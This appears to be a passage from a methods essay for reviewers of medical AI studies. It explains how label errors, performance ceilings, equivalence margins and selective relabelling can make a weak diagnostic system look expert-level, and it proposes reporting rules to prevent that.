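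Authors also call a system "expert-level" because its score doesn't differ significantly from the doctors'. Suppose a system and a doctor each match 85 of 100 labels, and on 20 cases one is right and the other is wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores runs from about −9 to +9 points, so the system could be nearly nine points worse. Reviewers should check that the authors chose the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and that the interval rules out anything larger.

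Wrong labels make that shortfall harder to choose. If 15% of the labels are wrong and the mistakes are independent, a true shortfall of five points appears as 3.5. Researchers willing to accept a true shortfall of five points must therefore set the limit at 3.5. In the example above, this raises the number of cases needed from about 630 to about 1,280 for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if the two are equal.

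Papers sometimes report a score above the ceiling without comment. In a small study, this could easily be due to chance. If the ceiling is 85%, a system at the ceiling has a standard error of five points on 50 cases, so it could plausibly score 90%. On 500 cases the standard error is 1.6 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the same score. The ceiling estimate may be too low, or the system may share the labellers' mistakes. Reviewers can ask whether the same people labelled the training and test data, and how the system scores against a different panel's labels.

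A ceiling may also come from another dataset. Pathologists scored 75% on Elmore and colleagues' breast biopsies, which were harder than ordinary cases. A developer who cited that figure as the ceiling for a system tested on ordinary biopsies would make the system look far better than it was. Reviewers should check that the ceiling and the score come from the same cases and the same kind of reader, with the same information.

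Some researchers recheck the labels only where the AI and the human grader disagree, as happened with some of the single-grader eye datasets. This can raise the AI's score but never lower it. If a second doctor sides with the AI on 50 of 150 disagreements in 1,000 cases, the AI's score rises from 85% to 90%. The FDA's 2007 guidance advises against estimating a test's performance from results revised this way. Reviewers should ask for the score against the original labels and for a recheck of a random sample of the cases where the AI and the grader agreed.

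A study can use a ceiling to excuse a weak system. If a system scores 65% and the ceiling is 75%, wrong labels explain the 25 points above the ceiling, but the ten points below it come from the system's own errors. That ten-point gap understates how often the system is wrong. When a quarter of the yes-or-no labels are wrong and the label mistakes are independent of the system's, a score of 65% corresponds to a true accuracy of 80%, so the system is wrong about one patient in five. Reviewers can check the system's score on cases where all annotators agreed, since poor labels are least likely to explain its errors there.

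### Do ceilings excuse weak systems?

Reporting ceilings may encourage such excuses. The people who estimate a ceiling often benefit from a low one, because it makes their system look nearly perfect. Fewer than four in ten of the studies of approved eye products were independent of the manufacturer. The estimate can also vary with the method chosen. On Inoshita's emotion data, a published classifier had 13 points left to gain under one method and none under another. Even researchers with nothing to sell can underestimate a ceiling, as Borgohain and Mariathas probably did when they suggested that physician disagreement caps the automatic grader's F1 at about its current level.

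The labels limit the score whether or not a study reports the ceiling. If the study omits it, readers may conclude that a weak system is as good as a doctor when disputed labels have shrunk the gap between them. A developer with a weak system may therefore gain more from omitting the ceiling than from reporting an honest one.

Other researchers can also test a published ceiling. If another group of doctors scores well above it, at least one of the assumptions behind it is probably wrong. If each reader's answers are available, anyone can estimate the ceiling with a different method.

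Some rules would make the excuse harder to use:

- The people who build a benchmark should publish its ceiling before anyone tests a system on it.
- Developers who claim that a system is close to the ceiling should measure the distance from the top of the estimated range, because a low estimate favours them.
- Authors should report the ceiling alongside the expected expert score and the score on unanimous cases.

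These safeguards don't work when each case has only one reading, because there is no disagreement to measure. Authors should then say that the ceiling is unknown instead of borrowing a figure from elsewhere. Second and third readings of perhaps 100 randomly chosen cases would give them a rough estimate.
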